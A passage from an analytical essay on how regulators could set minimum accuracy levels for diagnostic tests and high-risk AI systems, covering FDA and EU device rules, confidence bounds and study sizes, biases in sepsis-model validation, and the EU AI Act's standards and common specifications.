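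Experts have also set minimums for radiologists themselves. *Identifying Minimally Acceptable Interpretive Performance Criteria for Screening Mammography* (Carney et al., 2010) reports that a panel of radiologists thought a reader's results should prompt extra training if sensitivity was below 75%, or if specificity was below 88% or above 95%. Very high specificity is a concern because a radiologist who recalls very few women is probably missing cancers. The panel's minimums were lower than cmTriage's for sensitivity and higher for specificity, so two reasonable ways of using human performance gave different minimums for the same task.

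The results also depend on which clinicians a regulator chooses. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of retinopathy cases, measured against a similar reference standard. A rule of "as good as an ophthalmologist" could have allowed a system that missed two thirds of cases. IDx-DR's floor of 75% was just above the highest of these figures, though neither the trial report nor the FDA gives that as the reason.

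Comparing software fairly with clinicians takes care because a clinician works at one combination of sensitivity and specificity, while software can work at many. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, a study of migrant screening, set each system's cut-off to match the radiologists' specificity and then compared sensitivity, and also did the reverse. The study judged the systems against laboratory results as well as radiologists' readings. Software that found a case the radiologist had missed would be marked wrong if the readings were the only reference standard. The ContaCT study had this limitation, because neuroradiologists decided which scans showed a blockage.

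Whether clinicians' accuracy is the right minimum for software depends, as with the home HIV tests, on what patients would get otherwise. Using clinicians as the benchmark therefore requires the reasoning about consequences that it seems to avoid. The benchmark is also of little use for software that assists a clinician. The FDA has a separate category for such software, set out in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis*. The useful evidence for this category is whether radiologists do better with the software than without it.

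### European device law and the AI Act

In the EU, software that reads scans generally falls under the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 alongside the diagnostics regulation. Diagnostic devices must have "sufficient accuracy" for their intended purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy, but the regulation gives no numbers. When planning the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer specifies how it will judge, based on the state of the art in medicine, whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A notified body reviews the evidence for most diagnostic software.

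As in the United States, any minimum accuracy is therefore likely to be in the manufacturer's own documents, but outsiders can see much less of those documents in Europe. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* searched the EU's medical device database for software that detects bleeding in the brain and found no comprehensive results, and EU officials confirmed that the database lacked detailed public information on AI radiology tools. The law relies on the state of the art, which is hard to establish without this information.

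From August 2028, high-risk software must also meet the AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy. The European Parliament and Council, in their 2026 amendment, treat both device regulations as part of Section A of Annex I, a list of product laws that apply together with the AI Act. They also allow the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law gives equivalent protection. If the Commission did this for accuracy, manufacturers would need to meet only the "sufficient" level in device law. The two levels would be hard to show as equivalent because neither is defined by a number.

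The amendment also calls for technical standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. Such a standard could set minimum accuracy levels for particular medical uses.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulations would move them to Section B of the AI Act's annex. According to the European Parliament and Council, products in that section are mostly not directly subject to the Act, and the laws governing those products will in time incorporate matching requirements. If legislators adopt the move, a numeric accuracy minimum for medical AI would probably have to be set through device law.

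No regulator appears to have set a numeric minimum for the accuracy of a medical device built on a language model. The FDA's imaging rules apply to software that reads scans or photographs and returns a defined kind of result, so they would not fit a device that answers questions in free text. A language model with a narrow intended purpose would be easier to regulate. For example, if a hospital used one only to flag radiology reports that mention a possible cancer, a regulator could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity in the usual way.

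## Proving that a system meets the floor, before and after release

A floor of 85% sensitivity can be easy or hard to meet, depending on the evidence a maker has to provide. Suppose a product really detects only 75% of cases. In a study with 20 cases, it has about a 23% chance of detecting at least 17 and appearing to meet the floor. With 200 cases, that chance falls below one in a thousand. If the law specifies only the 85% floor, the maker can choose the smaller study, which is cheaper and easier to pass.

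### Estimates and confidence bounds

The share of cases that a product detects in a study, such as 17 out of 20, is only an estimate of its true sensitivity. If only the estimate has to meet the floor, a product whose true sensitivity is exactly at the floor will pass about half the time. Korevaar and colleagues therefore want the lower confidence bound to meet the floor too, so that the study rules out true values below it. With a one-sided 95% bound, a product exactly at the floor passes only about 5% of the time.

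If the floor applies to the estimate, users bear the risk that a poor product did well in its study by chance. Applying the floor to the bound shifts the risk to the maker, whose good product may fail because the study tested too few people. This may have happened to one of the sore-throat rules.

The EU requires a laboratory HIV test to detect all 500 positive specimens in its panel. If the specimens behave like a random sample, a test with a true sensitivity of 99.4% has a 5% chance of detecting them all (0.994^500). A test with no misses in the panel could therefore still miss about one infection in 170. As a rough guide, a study without misses cannot rule out a miss rate of three divided by the number of cases.

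A regulator also has to specify how to calculate the bound. The figure of 99.4% is one-sided. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, is 99.3%. The Score method, which the FDA names for influenza tests in the Federal Register, gives 99.2%. These differences are trivial with 500 cases, but they matter with 23, the number in the US trial of the INSTI home HIV test. For 23 detections out of 23, the three calculations give bounds from 85.2% to 87.8%, so a product could pass or fail a floor of 87% depending only on which one is used.

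The FDA's influenza floors apply to both the estimate and the bound. Using both makes sense because a maker with a mediocre test could meet a bound of 70% by running a very large study. A test that detected 730 of 1,000 cases would have a lower bound just above 70%, but it would fail the FDA's minimum estimate of 80%.

### How many cases a study needs

Researchers often skip this calculation. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published accuracy studies in which no more than 11% justified their sample size. The inputs are the floor, f, and a realistic guess at the product's true performance, t. A standard formula for the number of cases is:

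cases = [(1.645 × √(f(1 − f)) + 1.282 × √(t(1 − t))) / (t − f)]²

The 1.645 limits a product exactly at the floor to about a 5% chance of passing, and the 1.282 gives a product whose true performance is t a 90% chance. The same formula gives the number of non-cases needed to prove specificity.

Korevaar and colleagues work through an example for the sore-throat rules, where the floors for sensitivity and specificity were both 85%. If a rule's true sensitivity is 92%, the study must include 179 children with a streptococcal infection. If the rule's true specificity is 95%, the study must include 76 children without one. At a prevalence of 35%, researchers would have to recruit about 512 children to find 179 cases. About 333 of those children would not have the infection, far more than the 76 required, so the number of cases determines the study's size.

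The table applies the formula to other values of true sensitivity, again with a floor of 85%.

| True sensitivity | Cases needed | People to recruit at 35% prevalence | People to recruit at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76 | 218 | 7,600 |
| 92% | 179 | 512 | 17,900 |
| 90% | 378 | 1,080 | 37,800 |
| 88% | 1,120 | 3,200 | 112,000 |

Proving that a product meets a floor is very expensive when the floor is just below what good products can achieve. If a regulator requires a lower bound of 85%, products in practice need to reach 90% or more, unless their makers can afford enormous studies. When the condition is rare, makers can save money by collecting known cases, as they do for the EU's HIV panel, instead of recruiting everyone who comes along. The regulator then has to control which cases they collect.

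A study needs more people if the product has to pass separately in each subgroup. Suppose there are four age groups of equal size, each with a prevalence of 35%. With 179 cases in each group, a product with 92% sensitivity has a 90% chance of passing in any one group but only a 66% chance of passing in all four. Restoring the overall chance to 90% takes about 254 cases per group, or roughly 2,900 people in total, compared with 512 when the product has to pass only once. If a group makes up only 5% of patients, a study that recruits every patient in turn needs more than 10,000 people to find 179 cases in that group.

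Even a very large study can include too few cases in some patient groups. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Under one definition of sepsis, there were only ten cases among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. Even if the software had detected all ten, the one-sided lower bound on its detection rate for that group would have been 74%.

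As a compromise for influenza tests, the FDA sets no separate floors for age groups, but it asks makers to report results by age and checks that they are similar before it clears a test. This costs less than testing each group against its own floor, but "similar" is a judgement, and a small study may miss a real difference. A regulator could also set the full floor for the whole population and a lower one for each subgroup, which would at least rule out very poor performance in any of them.

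### How a study can flatter a product

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a badly designed study. This problem is unusually well documented for the software that Dutta and colleagues tested. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The software calculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

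In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays. The software missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The software's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance), much worse than the company had reported. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the software identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

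Part of the gap came from the reference standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Dutta and colleagues later measured how much the definition can matter by testing the second version of the software, released in 2022, against three established definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and the same scores, the AUC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one used in research and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. A maker who could choose the definition after seeing the results would naturally choose the one that gave 0.94.

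Obvious cases and obvious non-cases also raise a system's measured accuracy. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and fewer than 0.3% of them had sepsis by the research definition. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Correctly ruling out sepsis in someone with a sprained ankle improves the overall figure, although doctors can do that without software. For influenza tests, the FDA recommends fresh specimens from patients enrolled one after another, which makes it harder to select easy ones. It may accept frozen specimens when fresh positives are scarce, but generally reports those results separately.

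Accuracy figures are also distorted if researchers check positive results more often than negative ones. Suppose they apply the earlier invented test, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to 100 cases and 9,900 non-cases. They then give the reference test to everyone who tested positive but to only a tenth of those who tested negative. They would find about one of the 10 missed cases and report a sensitivity of 99% instead of 90%. They would also report a specificity of about 66% instead of 95%, because most of the correct negatives would be left out. A maker who checked only positives would report a sensitivity of 100%.

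Sepsis studies have a version of this problem that is hard to avoid. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model at four US health systems. They identified cases from hospital records, and counted a patient only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors didn't recognise a patient's sepsis and the software missed it too, the 'miss' was counted as a correct negative. Alerts could also make the software look better by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. They found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new version arrived, which suggests this second effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the second effect by hiding the scores from clinicians during the study.

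Excluding patients from a study can matter just as much. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The researchers set the cut-off at each site to give a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients. Counting the excluded cases as missed would lower sensitivity to between 42% and 54%. A regulator should require this calculation, because patients the software cannot assess are no better off than those it wrongly clears.

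The definition of a detected case can change the result too. Wong and colleagues counted a case as detected if any score during the hospital stay passed the cut-off before sepsis began. When they instead asked whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours, sensitivity at the same cut-offs fell to between 25% and 44%, and staff would have to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The first count suits a decision to watch a patient closely for days, and the second suits an alarm that calls a doctor to the bedside, so a floor has to specify which one it uses.

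Studies that rely on experts can hide errors by ordinary users. OraQuick's sensitivity, for example, fell from 99% with trained staff to 93% at home. With software, test data can also leak into training. A system trained on a patient's scan may recognise it without having learned anything useful about the disease. The FDA therefore says that test data should be independent of training data and generally come from different sites.

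Inputs can also leak information about the answer. Epic's first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect it. Dutta and colleagues checked the second version for this kind of leak by removing scores from after particular clinical actions. Under the research definition, removing scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. Removing those from after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that fall may come from a change in the mix of patients, because a measure of precision rose at the same time.

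Outside testing sometimes roughly matches the maker's own results. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which covers several of the company's tools, found that they generally performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own. A regulator cannot know in advance whether outside testing will support a maker's figures, so it has good reason to require testing by someone other than the maker.

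### When performance depends on the site

The four health systems needed very different cut-offs to reach a sensitivity of 60%. The cut-off was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of cases. At the chosen cut-offs, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. Performance was generally better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing and worse at specialist hospitals with more complex patients.

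Each health system had also retrained the model on data from its own past patients before using it, so each ran slightly different software. A laboratory test is sold in a fixed form, so a regulator can reasonably treat one good study as evidence about every unit. When each customer adjusts the software, a study before release shows only that the product can meet the floor somewhere. The maker could reduce the uncertainty by testing at several varied sites, and each buyer could run a smaller test before switching on the alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend such local checks and note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without them.

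### Checking again after release

Performance can also change over time. The FDA's annual testing of influenza tests addresses one cause, viral mutation. Each year the CDC makes a panel of recent strains available to every manufacturer at the same time, with a standard protocol so that results are comparable. Manufacturers must publish their last three years of results by 31 July. If the government declares an emergency over a new strain, manufacturers must check their tests against it within 30 days of hearing that samples are available and publish the results within 60 days.

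This is a much weaker check than the original floor. A test counts as detecting a strain if it gives a positive result at any concentration of virus, and the FDA warns that this does not directly show how the test performs on patients. The programme can therefore reveal that a test misses a strain entirely, but it might not reveal a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If a test fails to detect a strain, its maker must add that limitation to the label.

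A public body could run a similar programme for AI by testing systems every year on a new set of recent cases. It would have to keep the cases secret, because a software maker that received them could train on them and improve its score without improving its product.

Makers also change their own software, so a study of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to agree to such changes in advance for all types of device. Under the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The maker can then update the software without a new application for each covered change. The guidance also covers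 when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Plans can include software that keeps learning automatically.

The law allows the FDA to attach performance requirements to a plan, so a floor can also apply to every later version. But repeated testing gives a maker more chances to pass by luck. If it tests ten versions whose accuracy is exactly at the floor, each on fresh data and with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing test data is also a problem, because developers gradually adapt the software to those cases. A sound plan would limit the number of attempts, require the maker to report failures and set aside new data for each major update.

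Pre-agreed changes also do not raise the standard for competitors. When another company seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing one, the FDA must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, even if the existing product has improved for years since then.

The AI Act similarly lets systems that continue to learn change without a new conformity assessment if the provider specified and assessed the changes in advance. The provider must also have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still complies with the Act. Deployers must inform the provider about risks they find in use. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that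 protect fundamental rights.

Incident reports will probably reveal little about declining sensitivity. A student can complain if an exam-monitoring system wrongly accuses them, but nobody reports the cheating it missed. Routine data from deployers have the same weakness as a study that checks only positives, because staff who follow up alerts learn how many were right but almost nothing about the people the system cleared. To measure sensitivity, someone has to investigate a sample of negatives. In the invented example, only 10 of 9,415 negatives are missed cases, so checking 1,000 at random would find about one. Checking more of the people who scored just below the cut-off would find more, but the analysis must then correct for the uneven sampling. These checks work only if an investigation can establish who was really a case, which is not possible for every decision the Act covers.

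The number of cases also limits how quickly monitoring can detect a problem. MetroHealth, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year. At that rate, it could collect 179 cases in about five weeks. The smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts study had a combined 102 cases in 24 weeks, so together they would need almost ten months to collect the same number. Small deployers would have to pool their data, and the provider is best placed to organise that.

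There is still little evidence on how fast deployed systems deteriorate. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their study and found no decline. But they followed the software for less than six months and it did not change during that time, so the study could not show the effect of a new season or a new way of keeping records. Wong and colleagues describe drift caused by clinicians' reactions to alerts as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. The ideal comparison would run the software without showing clinicians its output, but the hospitals in their study already depended on the alerts.

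A model can stay in use long after a study finds problems with it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, according to company figures that Wong and colleagues report. The second version had been available for almost three years and performed better at all four health systems they studied. By contrast, after a fixed date the FDA could act against companies that sold influenza tests below the floor.

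## What the AI Act requires and who could set a number

The AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to choose an accuracy figure but contains none itself. This duty follows only from reading several provisions together, starting with the one on risk.

### From acceptable risk to a declared level

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system. They must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and take further measures until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a system that classifies people, that probability depends heavily on the error rate, so a decision about acceptable risk implies a limit on errors. If the maker of exam-monitoring software decides that wrongly flagging more than 10 in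 every 1,000 honest students would be unacceptable, it has set a minimum specificity of 99%.

Providers must then test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. These thresholds are performance floors, not cut-offs, because the system has to pass them. Providers must define them in advance, so they cannot choose a floor after seeing the results. Korevaar and colleagues recommend the same rule for diagnostic studies. The word "probabilistic" could mean only that the floor is a rate, such as 85% sensitivity. It could also mean that the provider must show, at some stated confidence, that true performance reaches the floor. The second reading would require confidence bounds, and therefore large studies, but the Act does not specify which reading applies.

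Article 15 of the AI Act requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life and the instructions for use to declare the accuracy levels and metrics. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the accuracy "against which" the provider tested the system and "which can be expected". The first phrase seems to mean the minimum accuracy and the second the study result, so a careful provider would state both. The instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, "when appropriate", report performance for particular groups.

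Finally, Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. This documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, not the public. It must include signed test reports, an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system, the overall expected accuracy, and the accuracy for the specific groups the provider intends the system to be used on. The group figures are compulsory here, so an authority may see differences between groups that a deployer does not.

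Annex IV requires providers to justify their choice of metrics, but does not expressly require them to justify the minimum level they set for each one. For example, a provider must explain why it measured sensitivity, but is not expressly required to explain why 85% is enough. That reasoning ought to appear in the description of the risk management system, which the Annex also requires, but a provider could keep it short. The Commission can amend Annex IV to reflect technical progress, so it could require providers to state each minimum level and how they derived it. Providers would still choose the numbers, but those numbers would be much easier to challenge.

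The 2026 amendment extends the option of giving the Annex IV information on a simplified form to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. The Commission will write the form, and notified bodies must accept it. Its design matters more now that more companies can use it. If it has no box for the accuracy floor, many providers will probably not explain theirs.

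### What counts as an acceptable error

Under Article 9, the provider must reduce a risk as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. These two tests can conflict. The feasibility test works well when a better design reduces both missed cases and false positives. It cannot settle where to set the cut-off, because a cut-off that reduces one increases the other. The provider has to decide which error matters more, and the Act does not specify how.

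The word "reasonably" in Article 9 may offer a third basis for a threshold. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. An authority could therefore require a further improvement whenever the harm it would prevent outweighs its cost. This test is close to the net benefit calculation for diagnostic tests, with the developer's costs added. Under it, a rare but grave error might justify expensive work, while a common but trivial one might not. Its weakness is that someone must weigh the harm against the cost. The Act requires that the risk "is judged" acceptable but does not specify who judges it, and for most systems the company selling the product does so first.

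### Accuracy as fitness for a purpose

The Commission's definition of accuracy, a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, makes sense given the range of products the Act covers. Some high-risk systems sort people into cases and non-cases, but others rank job applicants, estimate a risk or control equipment. The share of correct results would be a poor measure of how well software regulates pressure in a gas network.

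The definition makes the floor depend on the system's purpose, which the provider writes. Software that "suggests recordings for a teacher to review" can be less accurate than software that "detects cheating", just as a triage test can have a lower specificity than a test that leads straight to surgery. A provider might therefore lower its own floor by describing a modest purpose. *Recital 74* of the AI Act limits this tactic, because the purpose includes what the provider says in promotional and sales materials as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. A company that advertises a cheating detector would have trouble arguing that it only had to test it as a suggestion tool.

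### Providers and notified bodies

For now, providers set the minimum accuracy for their own systems. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III also assess their own compliance, so no one else has to review that minimum before release.

Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Where neither exists, a notified body must do the assessment. Because the standards are late, notified bodies could become the first outsiders to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. Their decisions would settle individual cases but would not create a public rule. The files are confidential, and one body could accept a false positive rate that another would reject.

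Declared accuracy will be easier to see. Providers of most Annex III systems must upload their instructions for use to a public EU database, though systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are exempt. Anyone will be able to compare the accuracy claims for rival exam-monitoring systems, but the comparison will be unreliable because each provider can choose its own metrics, test data and definition of cheating. Buyers of influenza tests had the same problem when makers used different comparators.

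### The accuracy standard is now a different document

The Act relies mainly on harmonised standards for technical detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them in ten areas, including accuracy. Two parts of the request are relevant to setting a numeric threshold. First, the standards must ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy" and require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels. Second, the standards must establish, "where justified", tools and metrics for measuring accuracy against "suitably defined levels" specific to certain systems.

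The second part comes close to a request for diagnostic-style floors, since it ties a level to a type of system and its intended purpose. But the words "where justified" leave the decision to the drafters. The standards must also be based on the state of the art, which the Commission defines as established good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Any floor set on that basis would follow what good products can already do, as the EU's floors for HIV tests seem to.

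Accuracy now has its own document, prEN 18229-4. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected prEN 18229-2, then called "Accuracy and robustness", to cover the accuracy requirement. By July 2026, prEN 18229-2 was about transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité in Luxembourg. The draft's project page at the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the old title above a summary about transparency. A second DIN project page, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for prEN 18229-4.

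The new draft is unlikely to set minimum accuracy levels. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the EU-funded standards programme StandICT.eu, describes the draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A document that applies equally to exam monitors and gas networks can include a method for choosing an accuracy level, but it can hardly specify the level itself. Two more specialised standards are in preparation, on evaluating computer vision and on evaluating systems that process language. Dividing the field by technology is wrong for this purpose, because the same vision model might look for weapons in luggage or for students glancing at their phones, and a missed case would have very different consequences in each use.

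The standards are also behind schedule. The Commission's request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, although the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gave it as August 2026. Both dates have passed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The quality management standard has been published, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that corresponds to Article 9, went to national members for comment in May. The accuracy project started less than 16 months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to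 slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), though this one can reuse earlier work. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it before the accuracy standard is finished.

### A standard without a number could protect a low floor

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, this shifts the burden to public authorities to prove that the system does not conform.

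If the accuracy standard requires providers only to choose a metric, set a floor, give reasons and test against it, a provider that does all this with a sensitivity floor of 60% could claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought 60% too low would have to prove it without an official figure to cite. In this respect, a purely procedural standard might leave the authority worse off than no standard.

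The Commission can prevent this, because it reviews each standard before citing it, and each standard must state which legal requirements it covers. The Commission could cite the accuracy standard for the duties to measure and declare accuracy, while making clear that the standard does not settle whether the declared level is appropriate. Providers would dislike the remaining uncertainty, but they would still know how to test their systems.

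Most people would not expect a technical committee to settle how many innocent people software may flag, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies usually avoid such questions. The committee drafting the standards does have members from more than 20 countries, including companies, researchers, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations, and anyone can comment on drafts through the national standards bodies. But the process is hard to follow from outside. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

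### Benchmarks and guidelines

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in accurate measurement. The provision covers how to measure accuracy, not how much is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

A good benchmark could still lead to a number indirectly. If an independent body tested every exam monitor on the same secret set of recordings, authorities would know the state of the art. A provider whose product detected 60% of cheating would have to explain why rivals detected 85% with the same false positive rate. The HIV specifications similarly require a direct comparison with a state-of-the-art device. The benchmark would not help if the whole field performed badly.

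The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, a duty that the 2026 amendment confirms without setting a date. Guidelines are the quickest route, because the Commission needs neither a standards committee nor a formal vote of member states. It could publish worked examples with specific error rates for a few common uses. The guidelines would not bind a court or create a presumption of conformity, but member states must take them into account when they set and apply penalties. A provider whose system did much worse than a published example would at least know that it needed to explain why.

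### The instrument that carries the HIV floors

The EU sets its minimum for HIV tests in common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself after a vote by a committee of member states. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the same kind of instrument. EU law defines a technical specification broadly enough to include required levels of performance, so common specifications under the Act could contain a minimum sensitivity and specificity. The rules on when the Commission may adopt them differ between HIV tests and AI.

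| | Diagnostics regulation, Article 9 | AI Act, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| When the Commission may act | No harmonised standard exists, existing ones are insufficient, or there is a public health concern | It has requested a standard and the request has failed, and no standard is cited or expected within a reasonable period |
| Whom it must involve | The group of national device regulators | The Act's advisory forum, after informing the EU's committee on standards |
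| Effect on companies | Comply, or justify a solution that is at least equivalent | The same |
| If a standard arrives later | No automatic repeal | The Commission must repeal the parts that overlap with it |

Under the AI Act, a request for a standard fails if the standards bodies reject it, miss the deadline, or deliver something that does not match the request or adequately address fundamental rights. The request on accuracy appears to have failed because the deadline was missed. It is harder to determine whether a standard is "expected within a reasonable period". CEN and CENELEC can argue that one is, now that prEN 18229-4 is under way. That argument will weaken the longer the work takes, especially if there is still no finished draft when the rules start to apply.

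The more serious obstacle would arise once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard that covers the accuracy requirement, because the Commission could then no longer use Article 41 to set common specifications for that requirement. The diagnostics regulation, by contrast, lets the Commission add common specifications when a harmonised standard exists but is not good enough. Under the AI Act, a procedural standard with no minimum accuracy levels could therefore block the Commission's main route to adding them. To use Article 41, the Commission would have to cite the standard only in part, or object to it and withdraw the citation.

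The 2026 amendment did not change Article 41, so these conditions remain, and it did not change Articles 9, 13 or 15 either. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council list common specifications among the tools that companies need in good time, and they tell the Commission to have supporting measures ready before the rules apply. This encourages the Commission politically but gives it no new power. The amendment also lets makers of machinery that uses AI rely on anything adopted under Article 41 until machinery law has its own AI specifications. In October, The Brussels Times reports, the Commission proposed new rules on standard-setting that would clarify when it can use common specifications as a back-up.

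Setting a floor means deciding how much harm to accept from each kind of error. Common specifications, besides being faster than standards, leave that decision to the Commission and national governments, which are more accountable for it than a standards committee is. The drawback is limited expertise. For HIV tests, the Commission could build on specifications from 2002 and a long record of published performance data, but it has nothing comparable for exam monitors. A number based on guesswork could exclude useful products or give poor ones official approval.

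### Do thresholds have to be uniform?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would probably be sceptical of all these routes. They identify four choices in any evaluation of accuracy, each of which involves values as well as technique:

1. which metrics to use
2. how to balance them against each other
3. which data to measure them on, and how to express the uncertainty
4. what level to accept

The choices depend on one another, since a level means little until the provider has made the other three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" because high-risk uses vary and the choices involve value judgements. They want providers to make the choices deliberately, document them and open them to disagreement.

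Diagnostic regulation supports the objection to a uniform threshold if "uniform" means one number for every high-risk system. No regulator has set a single minimum sensitivity for all diagnostic tests. The EU's minimums differ between HIV and COVID-19 tests, and the FDA's can differ even between influenza A and influenza B.

The same record shows that regulators can set numbers without applying one number to everything. Regulators of diagnostic tests make each of the four choices separately for each type of test, and the Commission made all four in its rules for HIV tests. These choices involve value judgments, and the Commission gives thin reasons for them, but the minimums have worked well enough to stay in use. The Commission needed to cover only some of the tests in the highest-risk class. Under the AI Act, it could likewise start with two or three uses where errors are measurable and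 serious.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue more narrowly that the right floor for the same software and disease depends on how the software is used. They describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year and family doctors refer other people who have a suspicious mole. AI that replaces the dermatologists' check-ups should perform better than the dermatologists, but AI that only supplements visits to the family doctor could be useful at a lower level of performance. They add that people may reasonably demand more of software than of a human, for example because its decisions are harder to contest.

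Diagnostic regulators address part of this problem by setting different requirements for tests with different roles, such as first and confirmatory HIV tests. This approach has limits, since the FDA set no numbers for its broad categories of imaging software. A category such as "AI used in education" would be far too wide for a minimum accuracy threshold, but "software that flags possible cheating in remote exams for staff to review" might be narrow enough.

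Providers who set their own accuracy threshold also make a value judgement, and they save money when the threshold is low. Documenting their choice helps only if someone with the power to object reads the documentation.

### What an authority could do about a low floor

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can obtain a provider's technical documentation and its training and test data and, in some circumstances, its source code. If a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. It must tell the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object.

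Suppose a company sells an exam monitor with floors of 60% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. An authority would do best to start with breaches it can establish without deciding what the floors should have been. The company would break the law if it did not set its floors before testing, as Article 9 requires, if the system did not perform as its instructions declare, or if the company did not report accuracy for different groups of students.

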